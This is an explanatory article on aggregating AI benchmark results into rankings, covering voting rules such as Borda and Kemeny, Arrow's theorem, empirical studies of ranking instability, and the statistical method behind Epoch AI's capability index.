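The *Borda count*, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in 1781, gives $x$ one point for every AI model it beats on every benchmark:

$$\text{Borda}(x) = \sum_{y \neq x} n_{xy}.$$

Dividing by $n(m-1)$, the number of comparisons that $x$ takes part in, gives the mean win rate. The two therefore rank the AI models in the same order if every model has a result on every benchmark.

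The *Kemeny ranking* is the order with the fewest disagreements with the benchmarks, summed over all pairs of models. An order that places $x$ above $y$ has $n_{yx}$ disagreements on that pair, where $n_{yx}$ is the number of benchmarks that rank $y$ above $x$. When the majority results for each pair form a consistent ranking without ties, that ranking is also the Kemeny ranking, because it has the fewest possible disagreements on every pair. Otherwise, finding the Kemeny ranking requires a search through the possible orders. Ten AI models have 3.6 million possible orders, and the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large table. Rofin and colleagues left the rule out of their toolkit for this reason.

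In the example, Q ranks the AI models A, B, C, while P ranks them B, C, A and H ranks them C, A, B. A majority of the benchmarks puts A above B (Q and H), B above C (Q and P) and C above A (P and H), so majority rule doesn't produce a ranking. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. They are fairly rare with so few models. If three benchmarks ranked three AI models at random, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings would give a cycle.

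The Borda count gives A, B and C three points each. The Kemeny rule produces a tie between the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, each of which has four pairwise disagreements with the benchmark rankings. Any other rule that treats all benchmarks equally and all AI models equally must also produce a three-way tie, because renaming A as B, B as C and C as A gives the same three rankings. Any basis for separating the three models must therefore come from the sizes of their scores.

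A weak newcomer can break the Borda tie, though. The table shows the points when one more AI model joins.

| Newcomer (scores on Q, P, H) | A | B | C | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 3 | |
| D (0.75, 0.30, 0.05) | 6 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| D′ (0.60, 0.45, 0.05) | 5 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| D″ (0.60, 0.30, 0.15) | 6 | 5 | 6 | 1 |

Each newcomer finishes last with a single point, and the model it beats to earn that point falls behind. D beats C on the four-option questions, D′ beats A in programming, and D″ beats B in hard mathematics. To push a particular rival down, a developer could enter a weak AI model that beats that rival on some benchmark.

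Majority doesn't have this problem, because the vote between A and B involves no other model. The Kemeny ranking does have it, although D, D′ and D″ don't change its three-way tie. In Zhang and Hardt's example with nine tasks and three AI models, model 1 beats 2 by six tasks to three, 2 beats 3 by seven to two, and 3 beats 1 by five to four. The Kemeny ranking is 1, 2, 3, which overrides only the closest of the three votes. If model 2 is removed, only the vote between 3 and 1 remains, and 3 moves above 1.

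### HELM's change of rule

HELM, the evaluation suite from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), ranked AI models by mean win rate in its early leaderboards. *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) describes HELM's original goal as covering many scenarios with metrics such as accuracy, fairness, toxicity and efficiency. These metrics have no common unit, so counting wins was a natural choice.

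Later HELM leaderboards use a mean score. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) averages seven Arabic benchmarks, and a September 2025 leaderboard for long documents averages five tests. With this change, a new entrant can no longer alter the order of two AI models already in the table. But the mean score also brings back the problem of combining results measured in different units.

The results for long documents show how much the choice of rule can matter. GPT-4.1 comes first under either rule. The following results for the next four of the eleven AI models come from applying the Borda count to Stanford CRFM's published scores, with half a point for a tie.

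| AI model | Mean score | Place by mean | Borda points (out of 50) | Place by Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.530 | 2 | 32.5 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.527 | 3 | 35 | 3 |
| Palmyra X5 | 0.525 | 4 | 33.5 | 4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.519 | 5 | 36 | 2 |

Llama 4 Maverick scores higher than GPT-4.1 mini on three of the five tests, by 0.07, 0.007 and 0.001, while GPT-4.1 mini scores higher on the other two, by 0.09 and 0.04. GPT-4.1 mini has the higher mean because its leads add up to more, but Maverick has the higher Borda count because it leads on more tests. Each test had only 100 items, so Maverick's 0.001 lead on summarising novels is almost certainly noise, yet it counts as a full win in the Borda count.

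The mean gives more weight to tests with widely spread scores. The eleven AI models' scores span only 0.066 on the summarisation test but 0.32 on one of the question-answering tests, so summarisation affects the mean about a fifth as much as that test does. The Borda count weights both tests equally.

Combining rankings also makes second place depend on a weaker AI model. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite finishes well below both Maverick and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but it beats Gemini 2.0 Flash on summaries by 0.004, which leaves Maverick alone in second place. Without Flash Lite in the table, Maverick and Gemini 2.0 Flash would tie for second at 31 points.

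### Arrow's theorem

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that problems of this kind are not specific to the Borda count. The theorem applies when there are at least three AI models and at least two benchmarks. It concerns rules that take one ranking from each benchmark and return an overall ranking, and it lists five conditions:

- Every pattern allowed: the rule gives an answer for every logically possible combination of rankings.
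- A proper ranking: the answer compares every pair of AI models, possibly as a tie, and contains no cycles.
- Unanimity: if every benchmark ranks $x$ above $y$, so does the overall ranking.
- Independence of other AI models: the overall order of $x$ and $y$ depends only on how each benchmark orders $x$ and $y$.
- No dictator: there is no single benchmark whose every preference automatically becomes the overall preference, whatever the other benchmarks show.

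Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions. Most people would accept each condition on its own, so it helps to know which one each familiar rule breaks.

| Rule | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|
| Pairwise majority | A proper ranking |
| Borda count, mean win rate | Independence |
| Kemeny ranking | Independence |
| Rank by one chosen benchmark | No dictator |
| Always rank alphabetically | Unanimity |

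The running example nearly proves the theorem for rules that treat all benchmarks equally and all AI models equally. Under independence, such a rule can rank each pair of models using only that pair's vote count. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two benchmarks to one, so the rule has to treat the three pairs alike. Ranking the winner of a two-to-one vote higher produces a cycle, and ranking the loser higher produces the same cycle in reverse, so the rule has to call every two-to-one vote a tie.

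That fails on another table. Suppose the three benchmarks give the orders A, B, C; B, A, C; and A, C, B. The vote is two to one between A and B and also between B and C, so the rule ties A with B and B with C. A must then tie with C, which breaks unanimity because every benchmark ranks A above C. Arrow's result is much stronger, because it replaces equal treatment with the far weaker condition that no benchmark is a dictator.

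Arrow's theorem covers only rules that use rankings. The plain mean of raw scores gives a proper ranking, respects unanimity, has no dictator and keeps the order of two AI models independent of the other models. This does not contradict the theorem, because the mean uses the sizes of the leads. However, an evaluator can rely on this exception only if they can defend a common unit for the benchmark scores. Without one, the theorem applies in full, as in Sen's result on interval scales.

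The theorem also assumes that the rule must handle every possible pattern of rankings. It shows that any given rule will fail on some table of rankings, but not necessarily on the evaluator's table. It applies only to complete rankings, so an evaluator willing to leave some pairs unranked can meet the other four conditions.

### How unstable real rankings are

Rofin and colleagues tested several of the eight voting rules in their toolkit, Vote'n'Rank, on the leaderboards of GLUE, with 30 systems, and its successor SuperGLUE, with 22. They started with two randomly chosen systems, added the others one by one, and counted how often an added system changed the order of the first two.

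On GLUE this happened 8.0 times on average under the Borda count, 5.3 times under *plurality*, which counts only first places, and 2.8 times under *Copeland's rule*, which subtracts a system's majority defeats from its majority wins. It never happened with the mean score. Plurality and Copeland's rule are more stable than the Borda count partly because they leave systems tied. Plurality left 25 of the 30 systems tied, and Copeland's rule left 6. Replacing the mean with a voting rule also raised the human baseline on GLUE by up to 13 places.

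Zhang and Hardt asked whether stability comes at a price. They define a benchmark suite's *diversity* as the extent to which its tasks disagree about the ranking. If $R_x$ is the sum of AI model $x$'s ranks over the $n$ tasks and $\bar{R}$ is the average of these sums over the $m$ AI models, then

$$\text{diversity} = 1 - \frac{12 \sum_x (R_x - \bar{R})^2}{n^2 (m^3 - m)}.$$

Diversity is 0 if all tasks give the same ranking, and about 1 if the rankings are random. In the example with three AI models, every rank sum is 6, so diversity is exactly 1. Adding D, which loses nearly every comparison, lowers it to 0.62. The measure therefore depends on the AI models in the table as well as the tasks, and a suite will look less diverse if its leaderboard includes some very weak models.

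Their second measure, *sensitivity*, is the largest change in the ranking that irrelevant changes could cause. They measure it both as the share of pairs that swap order and as the longest move by any one AI model, where 1 means a move from top to bottom. For suites that rank by mean win rate, the irrelevant change is adding weaker models. Zhang and Hardt ranked the top fifth of each leaderboard, then searched the rest for the set of models whose addition would change this ranking most.

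For suites that average scores, newcomers have no effect, so Zhang and Hardt corrupted the answer keys instead. They keep a share $\alpha_j$ of the correct answers on task $j$ and replace the rest with random ones. The expected score of AI model $x$ becomes

$$\alpha_j s_{xj} + (1 - \alpha_j)\, p_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the score that any AI model gets on the corrupted part. Since $p_j$ is the same for everyone, it cannot affect the order. Zhang and Hardt argue that the corruption should be harmless because it preserves the ranking on each task. But it shrinks the differences on task $j$ by a factor of $\alpha_j$, which has the same effect on the overall order as giving the task a lower weight. In the example, corrupting half of P changes the order of the raw means from B, C, A to A, C, B, a complete reversal.

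Zhang and Hardt applied the measures to seven suites that average scores and eleven that use win rates. The table gives their results for three of the seven that average scores.

| Suite | Tasks | AI models | Diversity | Share of pairs that swap | Longest move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 8 | 28 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| GLUE | 9 | 87 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.72 |
| OpenLLM | 6 | 100 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.86 |

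Among suites that average scores, Zhang and Hardt found a correlation between diversity and sensitivity of 0.96 when they counted swapped pairs and 0.77 when they used the longest move. For suites that use win rates, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.50. They conclude that designers face a trade-off between diversity and stability, and that no existing suite does better than a straight line between two artificial extremes. One extreme is a single task copied 100 times, which is perfectly stable but has no diversity. The other is a set of 100 random rankings.

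Some of this link follows from the definitions. No set of weights can reverse the order of $x$ and $y$ if $x$ is better on every task, but a sufficiently lopsided set always can if each is better on some tasks. In the main test, the corruption could keep as little as 1% of a task's answers, which is equivalent to letting one task count a hundred times as much as another. Few index makers would consider weights that uneven.

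The results for milder corruption are therefore more informative. When at least half the answers on every task were left intact, no task could count more than twice as much as another. Even then, 13% of pairs on OpenLLM swapped order, and one AI model moved 45% of the way through a list of 100. The Artificial Analysis index gives some evaluations three times the weight of others, so a factor of two is well within the ordinary range of disagreement about weights.

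The win-rate figures also need careful interpretation. More than half of the eleven suites had a longest move of at least 0.5, but seven of the eleven test AI models that generate images and have only 26 entrants each. The top fifth is then about five models, so a move of 0.5 is two places. The search also looks for the worst possible set of new models, which is useful for finding out what could go wrong but exaggerates the likely effect of the next few releases.

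### When the voters agree enough

In response, Gordienko and colleagues question the condition that every pattern of rankings must be allowed, because benchmark results are not arbitrary. If the rankings have enough structure, pairwise majority gives a proper ranking and meets Arrow's remaining conditions. They consider three kinds of structure.

Rankings are *single-peaked* if one can arrange the AI models along a line so that each voter has a favourite somewhere on it and likes the others less the further they lie from that favourite in either direction. The line might run from small to large AI models, for instance, with speed favouring one end and accuracy the other. On MMLU's questions about human ageing, three metrics each prefer a different AI model:

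| AI model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Answer length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 85.7% | 0.472 | 1.027 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 83.4% | 0.406 | 1.000 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.2% | 0.380 | 1.013 |

The models can be placed on the line in the same order as in the table. Accuracy is best at the top of the table, length in the middle and time at the bottom, and each measure gets steadily worse further from its best position. Majority rule ranks the June version of GPT-4 first, GPT-3.5 second and the November version of GPT-4 last.

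Majority voting cannot produce a cycle in such cases if the number of voters is odd. When the voters' favourites are listed in order along the line, the middle one beats every other AI model. Against any model to its left, it has the support of its own voter and of every voter whose favourite lies further right, who together make up more than half. The same holds for models to its right. Removing the winner leaves rankings that are still single-peaked, so repeating the argument finds second place, and so on down the list.

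Rankings are *group-separable* if every set of three or more AI models splits into two groups such that each voter ranks one whole group above the other. Voters may disagree about which group is better. For example, all the large models might rank above all the small ones on accuracy but below them on speed. Majority voting again produces no cycles if the number of voters is odd.

The last kind of structure is *near-consensus*, in which any two voters disagree about at most one pair of AI models. Any disagreement must then be about the same two models, which are adjacent in every ranking, so there can't be a cycle.

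The running example has none of these structures. If the rankings were single-peaked, the AI model in the middle of the line would never come last, but A, B and C each come last on one benchmark. Under group separability, one of the three would never come second, but each does once. Q and P order two pairs differently, which rules out near-consensus.

### Cycles and consistent rankings in HELM's data

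Gordienko and colleagues tested these ideas on HELM's results for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects. In formal logic, for example, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 beats a Qwen1.5 model on accuracy and answer length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and answer length, the same pattern as in the running example. They found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects.

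That figure is better evidence that cycles can occur than that they are typical. A subject counted if any three of six metrics gave a cycle among any three AI models. With 23 AI models in the data, each subject has up to 35,420 combinations of three metrics and three models, so finding one cycle is not surprising.

They then measured how often majority gives a proper ranking. They took 83 sets of three to nine AI models and 42 sets of three to six metrics, and formed the rankings for every subject, 198,702 cases in all. Majority gave a proper ranking in 93.65% of them, compared with 66.64% for random rankings of the same sizes.

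The average hides large differences between sets of metrics. Four of the six metrics in this test are versions of accuracy that differ only in how strictly they match the answer, and the other two are time and answer length. With three versions of accuracy, majority voting always gave a proper ranking. With two versions of accuracy and one efficiency metric, it did so in 99.94% of cases, but the two accuracy metrics are so similar that they win almost every vote together, so the result is little more than the accuracy ranking. With one version of accuracy and both efficiency metrics, which measure different things, it gave a proper ranking in 80.84% of cases.

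It also falls as the number of AI models grows.

| AI models | Metrics | Proper ranking in HELM's data | Proper ranking with random votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 98.3% | 94.4% |
| 5 | 3 | 94.0% | 67.6% |
| 9 | 3 | 80.0% | 14.2% |
| 9 | 4 | 58.5% | 0.03% |

Real metrics agree far more than chance would predict, and their advantage over random votes grows with the number of AI models. However, the rows for nine AI models come from a single set, and the lower figure for four metrics partly reflects ties, which are possible with an even number of voters. A public leaderboard may list a hundred AI models, and the trend suggests that a complete majority ranking of that many would rarely be free of cycles unless the voters ranked them almost identically.

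These results answer a somewhat different question, because the voters are metrics of performance on one subject, such as accuracy and time, whereas the voters in a composite capability score are benchmarks or subjects. Gordienko and colleagues note that their framework allows datasets as voters, but their main test does not use them that way. A composite of mathematics, coding and science tests probably lies somewhere between their cases, because stronger AI models tend to do better on all three, while higher accuracy often comes with lower speed.

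To get one ranking for all of MMLU, they need a second step that combines the 57 subject rankings. They choose the ranking that best represents the whole collection, roughly as a median represents a set of numbers. Their theorems cover only the first step, which handles one subject at a time. In the second step the subjects become the voters, and Arrow's theorem applies again unless the subject rankings also have a suitable structure. They may not, because Neuhof and Benjamini found in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* that rankings vary substantially from one MMLU subject to another.

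### When there is no full ranking

The three structures are sufficient for majority to work, but they are not necessary. When none of them holds, Gordienko and colleagues recommend the following steps:

1. Check the majority results directly. If they form a complete ranking without cycles, report it.
2. If they don't, look for one AI model that beats every other. Someone who only needs to choose an AI model can stop there.
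3. If there is no such winner, find the smallest group whose members all beat everyone outside it. Report this group as a shortlist, along with the conflicting results inside it.

Voting theorists call this shortlist the *Smith set*. In the example with D added, it consists of A, B and C, since each of them beats D by majority. The user can then choose from the shortlist according to what matters most to them. A software company, for instance, would pick B for its programming score.

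The steps proved useful when Gordienko and colleagues compared seven standard classification methods by accuracy, training time and prediction time on OpenML, a collection of 80 datasets. Only 4 datasets had one of the three structures, yet 40 gave a complete ranking. On another 21, one method beat all the others despite a cycle among them. Of the remaining 19, 18 gave a shortlist of fewer than seven methods.

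A shortlist is still not fully independent of which other AI models are in the table. If the table contains only A and B, A beats B and wins outright. If C is added, and it beats A but loses to B, the three models form a cycle and B joins the shortlist, even though neither A's results nor B's have changed. The vote between A and B also stays the same, so a reader who can see the votes between each pair of models can tell why B was added.

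Another option is to leave some pairs unranked. Rodemann and Blocher (2024), in *Partial Rankings of Optimizers*, compare optimisers, the algorithms that adjust an AI model during training, by speed and final performance. On each test problem, they rank one optimiser above another only if it is better on at least one criterion and no worse on the other. If the criteria conflict, the pair stays unranked. They then look at how these partial rankings vary across problems, instead of merging them into one. The most unusual result among the eight problems, which an average could easily have hidden, came from training an older type of neural network on the text of *War and Peace*, where the simplest optimiser beat two refinements of itself.

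Applied to benchmarks instead of criteria, this approach ranks one AI model above another only if the other does not score higher on any benchmark. It needs no common unit or weights, and adding a model cannot change how the existing models rank against each other. However, it may leave many pairs unranked. In the example, it ranks A and B above D but leaves every other pair unranked. It cannot rank C against D, for instance, because D scores 0.05 higher than C on the four-option questions.

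## Estimating capability as a hidden variable

*Item response theory* can compare AI models even when their benchmark results conflict or come from different benchmarks. It assumes that a single hidden ability underlies all of a model's scores, and it estimates that ability from them. The theory comes from educational testing, where examiners often have to compare students who took different exams.

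Suppose one student gets 60% on an easy exam and another gets 50% on a hard one. The percentages don't show which student is better, because they don't show how much harder the second exam is. Item response theory gives each student an ability $\theta$ and each question, or *item*, a difficulty $b$ on the same scale. The chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between the two:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}.$$

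Statisticians call this S-shaped curve *logistic*. A student whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. With a slope $a$ of 1, a student one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance, and a student one unit below it has a 27% chance. A larger slope makes the change more abrupt. Nobody can observe abilities, difficulties or slopes directly, so a computer searches for the values that together best fit the students' answers. A question gives the most information about students whose ability is close to its difficulty, so a simple addition problem won't show which of two mathematics professors is better.

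### From questions to benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method behind the ECI, which applies the same curve to whole benchmarks:

$$\text{expected score of } x \text{ on } j = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_j (C_x - D_j)}}.$$

Here $C_x$ is the capability of AI model $x$, and $D_j$ is the difficulty of benchmark $j$, defined as the capability at which the expected score is 50%. The slope $\alpha_j$ reflects how much the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If the tasks are about equally hard, a small gain in capability takes an AI model from failing most of them to solving most of them, so the slope is steep.

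Taking the log-odds of both sides turns the curve into a straight line:

$$\ln \frac{s_{xj}}{1 - s_{xj}} = \alpha_j (C_x - D_j).$$

The method is therefore a form of log-odds normalisation in which the data determine each benchmark's zero point and unit.

Ho and colleagues used average benchmark scores because results on individual questions are unavailable for many benchmarks. *BenchMIRT*, a 2026 method from the Allen Institute for AI, uses results on individual questions to identify which capabilities each benchmark measures.

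In the running example, one AI model can link two others that share no benchmark. Suppose A took only Q, B took only H, and C took both, and for simplicity that both slopes are 1. With Q corrected for guessing, C's log-odds are 0.41 on Q and −0.80 on H, so H appears to be 1.21 units harder than Q. A is 1.47 above C on Q, and B is 1.40 below C on H, which puts A 2.86 above B.

This gap is far too large, since A leads B by only 0.86 on Q and 0.81 on H in the full score table. The error comes from C, which is unusually good at hard mathematics given its score on the four-option questions. H is about 3.2 units harder than Q for A and B, but only 1.2 units harder for C. Using many AI models as links averages out such peculiarities, unless the linking models share them. The ECI also has to estimate the slopes, so each benchmark needs results from at least two AI models whose capabilities are known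 from other benchmarks.

Links can also form chains across generations of AI models. Epoch AI keeps old benchmarks such as HellaSwag and MMLU in the calculation, although the best models saturated them long ago. These benchmarks help place early models, some of which also took slightly harder tests. Later models took those harder tests too, and the chain continues this way to the present.

### Fixing the zero point and the unit

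The data can't determine where the scale starts or how large a point is. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty doesn't change the differences between them, so the expected scores stay the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the expected scores unchanged.

Two arbitrary choices settle the matter. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older test of commonsense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The ECI instead sets two AI models at fixed values:

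$$\text{ECI}_x = 130 + 20 \times \frac{C_x - C_{\text{Claude 3.5 Sonnet}}}{C_{\text{GPT-5}} - C_{\text{Claude 3.5 Sonnet}}}.$$

Applying this formula to Ho and colleagues' estimates gives values close to those Epoch AI listed in September 2026, shortly before it changed its method.

| AI model | Estimate by Ho and colleagues | Converted to the ECI scale | ECI, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 125.0 | |
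| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.81 | 130 | 130 |
| o1-mini | 2.16 | 138.3 | 136.6 |
| o1 | 2.28 | 141.2 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 146.7 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 150 | 150 |

The anchors set the zero point and the unit, but the claim that the scale is linear rests on the logistic curve. Let $K = e^{C}$ be a different measure of capability and $E = e^{D}$ the matching measure of difficulty. The equation becomes

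$$\text{expected score} = \frac{K^{\alpha}}{K^{\alpha} + E^{\alpha}},$$

which predicts exactly the same scores. Equal steps in $C$ are now ever larger steps in $K$, and no benchmark result could show which of the two scales is the linear one. Equal ECI steps do have a precise meaning, though, which is that they multiply the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. Whether such steps are also equally impressive is a separate question.

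### Fitting and checking the first version

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores for 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, so more than 80% of the possible model-benchmark pairs had no score. When a model had scores under several test settings, they used the highest, which probably favours models tested in more settings.

The capabilities, difficulties and slopes were estimated by *least squares*, which minimises the sum of the squared differences between actual and expected scores. A small penalty discouraged extreme estimates. The calculation usually takes a few seconds.

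Ho and colleagues found that the ranking broadly matched what people who use the AI models would expect, with GPT-5 above o3, for example. The equation also fitted the scores fairly well. The average $R^2$, the share of the variation in scores that it accounts for, was 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. However, the estimates were fitted to these same scores, so the figures show how well one number per AI model can describe existing results, not how well it would predict new ones. The largest errors suggested specialisation. Claude models, for example, did better than the equation predicted in coding and worse at recognising where photographs were taken.

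A stronger check used METR's time horizons, which were not part of the data. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between estimated capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the AI models that had both, and tested it on the rest. The $R^2$ was 0.85, compared with 0.75 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and a median of 0.62 for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. Part of this agreement arises because newer AI models do better on almost every test, so the comparison with single benchmarks is more informative than the 0.85 itself. Six benchmarks predicted time horizons better than the combined estimate did, but each had 13 or fewer results.

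The difficulty estimates were less reliable. Nearly every AI model scored low on the newest benchmarks, and at that end of the curve a large change in difficulty barely changes the expected score. Ho and colleagues thought their method overestimated these difficulties.

Their error bars were also hard to interpret. Each bar showed how far an estimate would have to move to make the overall fit 5% worse. A wide bar meant the data only loosely determined the estimate, but the bars didn't give the probability that the true value lay inside them.

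### The Bayesian version

In November 2026, Epoch AI switched to a *Bayesian* method, which starts with a range of possible values for every unknown and uses the data to work out how probable each value is. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives two reasons for the switch: better-justified uncertainty estimates and the ability to compare AI models directly. The equation for the expected score stayed the same.

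The new version adds an explicit description of noise. Epoch AI assumes that actual scores scatter around the expected score according to a *beta distribution*, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. If $\mu$ is the expected score, the standard deviation is

$$2\sigma_j \sqrt{\mu(1 - \mu)},$$

where $\sigma_j$ is the noise of benchmark $j$ at an expected score of 50%. With $\sigma_j = 0.1$, scores typically miss by 10 percentage points when the expected score is 50%, by 6 when it is 90% and by 2 when it is 99%. Each benchmark has its own $\sigma_j$, so a benchmark with erratic results has less influence on the estimates.

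The starting assumptions, called *priors*, are loose. Capabilities and difficulties can lie anywhere in a very wide range, with every value equally likely. Slopes must be positive, and noise must stay below 0.5, the largest possible standard deviation for scores between 0 and 1. The data determine how much slopes and noise levels typically differ between benchmarks, so the estimates for a benchmark with few results depend partly on results from the others. Epoch AI uses no information about when an AI model came out, who made it or how much computing power its training took.

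The resulting probabilities have no simple formula, so the computer draws thousands of complete sets of capabilities, difficulties, slopes and noise levels. Sets that fit the data and the priors well come up more often. An AI model's ECI is its average over all the draws, and its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. These intervals may not capture all the uncertainty that matters.

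One can estimate the probability that one AI model is more capable than another from the share of draws in which it is. Bogaart and colleagues report a 99% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. Separate intervals for the two models' capabilities would not be enough to calculate this probability, because they don't show which errors the two estimates share. For example, if a benchmark on which both models did well is harder than estimated, both are more capable than estimated, and their order may not change. Each draw accounts for such errors because it contains both capabilities and all the difficulties.

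Because Epoch AI rescales every draw to the two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, their scores have no uncertainty, and every other AI model's interval describes its position relative to them. Uncertainty about the gap between the anchors has the most effect on AI models that score outside that range. If the true gap were 5% wider than estimated, an AI model at 174 would drop to 171.9.

Another change is that an AI model now needs at least four benchmark scores between 0.1 and 0.9, rather than any four, because scores outside that range provide little information about its capability. If it qualifies, all its benchmark scores count, including those near 0 or 1. One drawback is that a very strong new AI model might have to wait for a capability score until testers have run it on enough hard benchmarks.

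The new method changed most published values only slightly. Bogaart and colleagues found that scores of AI models stronger than GPT-4 moved by about one point on average.

### How much each benchmark counts

The weights in the ECI follow from its equation rather than being set by hand. Epoch AI lists two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. WeirdML, which tests AI models on unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. An AI model therefore needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but about 13 on ARC-AGI.

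Suppose an AI model scores 49% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Solving the equation for capability gives

$$C = D + \frac{1}{\alpha} \ln \frac{s}{1 - s}.$$

The WeirdML score then implies a capability of $145.4 - 0.04/0.08 = 144.9$, and the ARC-AGI score implies $145.4 + 0.94/0.21 = 149.9$.

The combined estimate should give more weight to the more precise of the two. A one-point change in capability changes the expected score by $\alpha\mu(1-\mu)$, while the noise has a variance of $4\sigma^2\mu(1-\mu)$. Dividing the square of the first by the second gives the information that a score provides about capability:

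$$\text{information} \approx \frac{\alpha^2 \mu(1 - \mu)}{4\sigma^2}.$$

If both benchmarks are equally noisy, ARC-AGI gets about 85% of the weight and WeirdML 15%, and the combined estimate is 149.1. With $\sigma = 0.1$, an estimate from ARC-AGI alone would have a standard error of about 2 points, and one from WeirdML alone about 5. The two would have equal weight only if ARC-AGI were about 2.4 times as noisy as WeirdML. This calculation treats the slopes and difficulties as known, but the full method estimates them too.

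Unlike in a fixed-weight average, the weights also depend on the AI model's capability. At a capability of 165, ARC-AGI is nearly saturated, with an expected score of 98%. The expected score on WeirdML is 83%, and it gets 57% of the weight.

Under the formula, a benchmark is most informative when its difficulty is close to the AI model's capability. Epoch AI's claim that performance on harder benchmarks is more informative about general capability is therefore true for the strongest AI models, but not for all of them. An AI model with a capability score of 120 would score about 0.5% on ARC-AGI, so an easier test would give a far better estimate of its capability.

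### Perfect scores

To avoid infinite log-odds, Epoch AI records scores above 0.999 as 0.999 and scores below 0.001 as 0.001. Less than a week after Bogaart and colleagues announced the new method, Tim H pointed out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (2026) that the choice of limits affects the results.

The equation shows how large the effect could be on one benchmark. A perfect score capped at 0.999 has log-odds of 6.9, which on ARC-AGI corresponds to a capability of 178, 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty. With a cap of 0.99, it would correspond to 167, 22 points above the difficulty. On WeirdML, which has a shallower slope, the two caps correspond to 86 and 57 points above the difficulty.

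These figures overstate the effect on the final estimate, because the beta distribution allows for luck. If the noise on ARC-AGI is 0.1, the capability that makes a recorded score of 0.999 most probable is about 21 points above the difficulty, compared with about 17 points for a score of 0.99. The cap then makes a difference of 4 points instead of 11, and the AI model's other results reduce this further. But 4 points is almost as large as the record-setting gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra.

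Least squares was much less sensitive to the cap. If the expected score is 0.98, the error is 0.019 when a perfect score is recorded as 0.999 and 0.010 when it is recorded as 0.99. Both are small compared with the errors of about 0.1 that are common elsewhere in the table. The beta distribution is more sensitive because it assumes very little noise near 100% and its probabilities depend on the logarithm of the distance from 1. Moving the cap from 0.99 to 0.999 makes that distance ten times smaller, so the perfect score raises the estimate considerably more.

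A cap of 0.999 is also hard to justify for a small benchmark. An AI model that solves 97% of such tasks in the long run has about a 5% chance of getting 100 out of 100 right, so a perfect score on 100 tasks can't show that a model's true success rate is 99.9%. One could make the cap depend on the number of tasks, for instance by adding half a success and half a failure to every result. A perfect score would then count as 0.995 on a benchmark of 100 tasks and as 0.9995 on one of 1,000. The cap would still be somewhat arbitrary, but longer tests would count as stronger evidence.

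### The ECI and the seven properties

If the slopes, difficulties and noise levels are fixed, the ECI satisfies monotonicity, because a higher score on any benchmark always raises the estimated capability. But each new calculation re-estimates those quantities, so monotonicity can fail.

An AI model's estimated capability can fall when its result on a benchmark improves. Suppose benchmark J has a difficulty of 150, and two AI models both score 27% on it: W, whose other results put it at 140, and X, whose other results put it at 160. Since the weaker and stronger models did equally well, the best-fitting curve is flat, and J has no effect on X's estimate, which stays at 160. If X improves to 50%, the curve begins to rise and now predicts that an AI model at 160 would score about 62%. X falls short of that, so its estimate drops to 159.6. (The calculation uses a simplified fit in log-odds,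 with a noise of 0.5 and a standard error of 2 points for X's other results.) In practice, such reversals are probably small and rare, because one result hardly changes the slope of a benchmark that dozens of AI models have taken, and the ECI's priors rule out a completely flat curve.

Independence of other AI models fails more easily. Suppose X is removed from the table, so that W's 27% gives J a slope of 0.1. AI model Y has only one result, 73% on J, which puts it at 160. W's developer then finds better test settings that raise W's score on J to 38%, while W's other results keep it at 140. J's slope falls to 0.05 and Y rises to 170, overtaking a rival at 165, although neither Y's results nor the rival's have changed. The real index requires at least four informative scores, which makes such large jumps unlikely, but smaller ones can still reverse a close ranking.

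These two failures are side effects of learning about benchmarks from AI models' results, but the ECI's failure on duplicate-proofness is harder to defend. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that arbitrarily splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. The method treats each benchmark's noise as independent, so it counts a copy as new evidence. If ARC-AGI appeared twice in the earlier example, its share of the weight would rise from 85% to 92%, and the estimate from 149.1 to 149.5. The standard error would also shrink by about a quarter, even though the copy adds no information about the AI model. A plain average also gives extra weight to duplicates, but it doesn't report a false gain in precision.

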